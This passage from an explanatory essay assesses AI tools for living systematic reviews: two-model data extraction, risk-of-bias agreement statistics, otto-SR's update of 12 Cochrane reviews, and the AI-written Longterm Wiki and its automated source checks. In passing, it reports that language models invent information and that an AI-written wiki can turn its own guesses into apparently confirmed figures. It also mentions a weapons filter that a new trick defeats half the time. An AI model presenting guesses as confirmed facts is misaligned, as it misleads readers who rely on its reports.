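In the collaborative approach, two models, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, each extract the data, as two human reviewers would. In a test on a published living review, they gave the same answer 87% of the time, and 94% of those shared answers were correct. When they disagreed, each criticised the other's answer, which raised accuracy on those items from between 40% and 50% to 76%. Out of 100 items, that gives:

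errors where the models agreed: 87 × 0.06 ≈ 5

errors where they disagreed: 13 × 0.24 ≈ 3

A person who checks only the places where two models disagree will miss most of the errors, because both models may misread the same confusing table in the same way. Forum readers with similar backgrounds may likewise share a mistaken assumption.

Reviewers also judge how far they can trust each study, and results on how well AI does this conflict. On a scale where 1 is perfect, otto-SR's agreement with the reference judgements was 0.98 on the standard checklist for randomised trials and 0.74 on a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. But *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* compared ChatGPT-4o with Cochrane authors on 84 trials and found agreement of only 0.51. ChatGPT identified 53% of the trials that the authors considered at high risk of bias.

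The two papers used different systems, reference judgements and statistics. The otto-SR team used Gwet's AC2, and the other paper used weighted kappa. When nearly all the studies being rated fall into one category, AC2 can be high and weighted kappa can be low. If 95 of 100 trials are sound, a system that calls every trial sound will agree with the experts 95% of the time and catch none of the bad ones. The 53% is the more useful kind of figure for a review, because one bad trial can distort the result.

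Much less research covers the last task, rewriting the conclusions. Natarajan and colleagues describe a survey of 24 studies that used 34 AI or partly automated tools in living reviews. Most of the tools extracted data or judged the risk of bias, and only one helped publish updates. Current models can draft a new conclusion, but there is little evidence on how often the draft would be right.

### Twelve reviews in two days

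In the most ambitious test, which combined several of these tasks, the otto-SR team used the system to reproduce and update the main analyses of all 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library. Christian Cao, who leads the project at the University of Toronto, reported at a conference in May 2026 that the system had processed 146,276 records in two days, which he estimated would have taken people about 12 working years. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded none in the typical review. Some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews, because the team was also updating them.

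The additional studies made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. Two people checked the system's output before the team accepted these changes. The two-day figure therefore probably excludes some human work, though hardly enough to cancel the saving.

According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the team had not publicly released the system as of 2026, so other reviewers can't yet confirm this on their own subjects. The published results come from OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the results are more likely to understate than overstate what AI can do now.

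Slides from the National Academies describe a planned trial that would randomly assign tasks within 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews to people, to people with AI help or to AI alone. Researchers could drop tools that perform badly and add new ones partway through, so the trial could deal with models becoming outdated. The trial would take six to eight months and cover screening and data extraction, but not judging quality or rewriting conclusions.

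### A wiki that AI writes

Longterm Wiki covers AI risk and the organisations that work on it. Its creator describes it as an experiment in which language models write all the text, and places it somewhere between an official wiki and a personal project. Most of the work is done through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A basic page costs about $3–6 and a better one perhaps $10–30, so Jehn's $35,000 grant would pay for more than a thousand of the better pages. The wiki has many percentages and letter grades, and its creator warns that any without a citation may well be guesses by Claude.

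An automated system compares the wiki's records with outside sources. In May 2026, Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* had no records left under "Not Yet Checked", and the results had improved since an earlier count by Longterm Wiki that spring:

| | Earlier in spring 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records checked | 12,300 | 10,239 |
| Confirmed | 70% | 74% |
| Had problems | 20% | 13% |
| Impossible to verify | 10% | 13% |
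| Contradicted by a source | 384 records | 141 records |
| "Accuracy rate" on the page | 96% | 98% |

The accuracy rate counts only records that are confirmed, contradicted or out of date. It leaves out about 1,200 records with other problems, such as being only partly right. If these count as errors, the rate for May falls from 98% to 85%. The number of contradicted records fell by more than half, but the total number of records also fell by about 2,000, so the wiki may have removed some mistakes by deleting the entries.

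Few human-run wikis could check 10,000 facts against their sources, let alone publish the failures. But a person would spot some of Longterm Wiki's errors at once. One record listed an organisation's founders as two strings of letters and numbers, apparently internal database codes, and the automated check marked it only as unverifiable.

Most of the records are simple facts, such as a charity's revenue or a person's birth year. A page could have all of these right and still contain a poor conclusion about whether the charity's work reduces AI risk. For that conclusion, the reader is relying entirely on Claude's judgement and whatever direction the creator gave Claude.

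### Finding evidence and deciding what it changes

When text is cheap to produce, checking it becomes the main expense. If somebody who earns $50 an hour spends half an hour checking a basic page, the check costs $25, or four to eight times as much as the page. People are tempted to skip the check because AI's errors read fluently. Natarajan and colleagues warn that language models still invent information and can give different answers when the instructions change slightly, and conclude that people must verify the output. Software can quickly find out whether a cited paper exists, but checking whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it takes more work.

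An AI-written wiki can also end up citing its own errors as evidence. Longterm Wiki's creator suggests that people ask their own language model to read the wiki and summarise the parts they need. Suppose Claude guesses in a wiki article that some safeguard has a 30% chance of failing. A chatbot repeats the figure in a briefing, and a literature review cites the briefing. The next automated check finds the review and marks the 30% as confirmed. The figure now seems to have three sources, although nobody measured it. This danger is smaller if an AI-written reference labels guesses next to the number and counts only original data as confirmation.

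Meanwhile, there are more papers to screen, some of them written by AI. The number of academic papers doubles every 12 years, according to Coefficient Giving, and Heron and colleagues tell review teams to expect more records with each update. If the search in the example above returned 100,000 records instead of 10,000, with the same 100 eligible studies, otto-SR would leave people about 2,100 irrelevant records to deal with instead of 208, even though it was just as accurate. Papers with invented results would be a worse problem, because they would look eligible and pass the screen.

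Perfect AI screening could have reduced the workload of Cochrane's COVID-19 review teams and kept some of them going, but the finished versions of their reviews would still have had to wait for editors.

A team also has to decide what a new study changes. In the weapons filter example, AI could find the paper about the new trick on the day it appeared and record that the filter now stops only half of attempts. Whether a review should then advise governments not to rely on such filters depends on how many people could use the trick, whether the company has already blocked it and what other safeguards are in place. Careful experts could disagree about all three. A language model can set out the arguments, and may do it well, but unlike with screening, there is no answer key to score it against.
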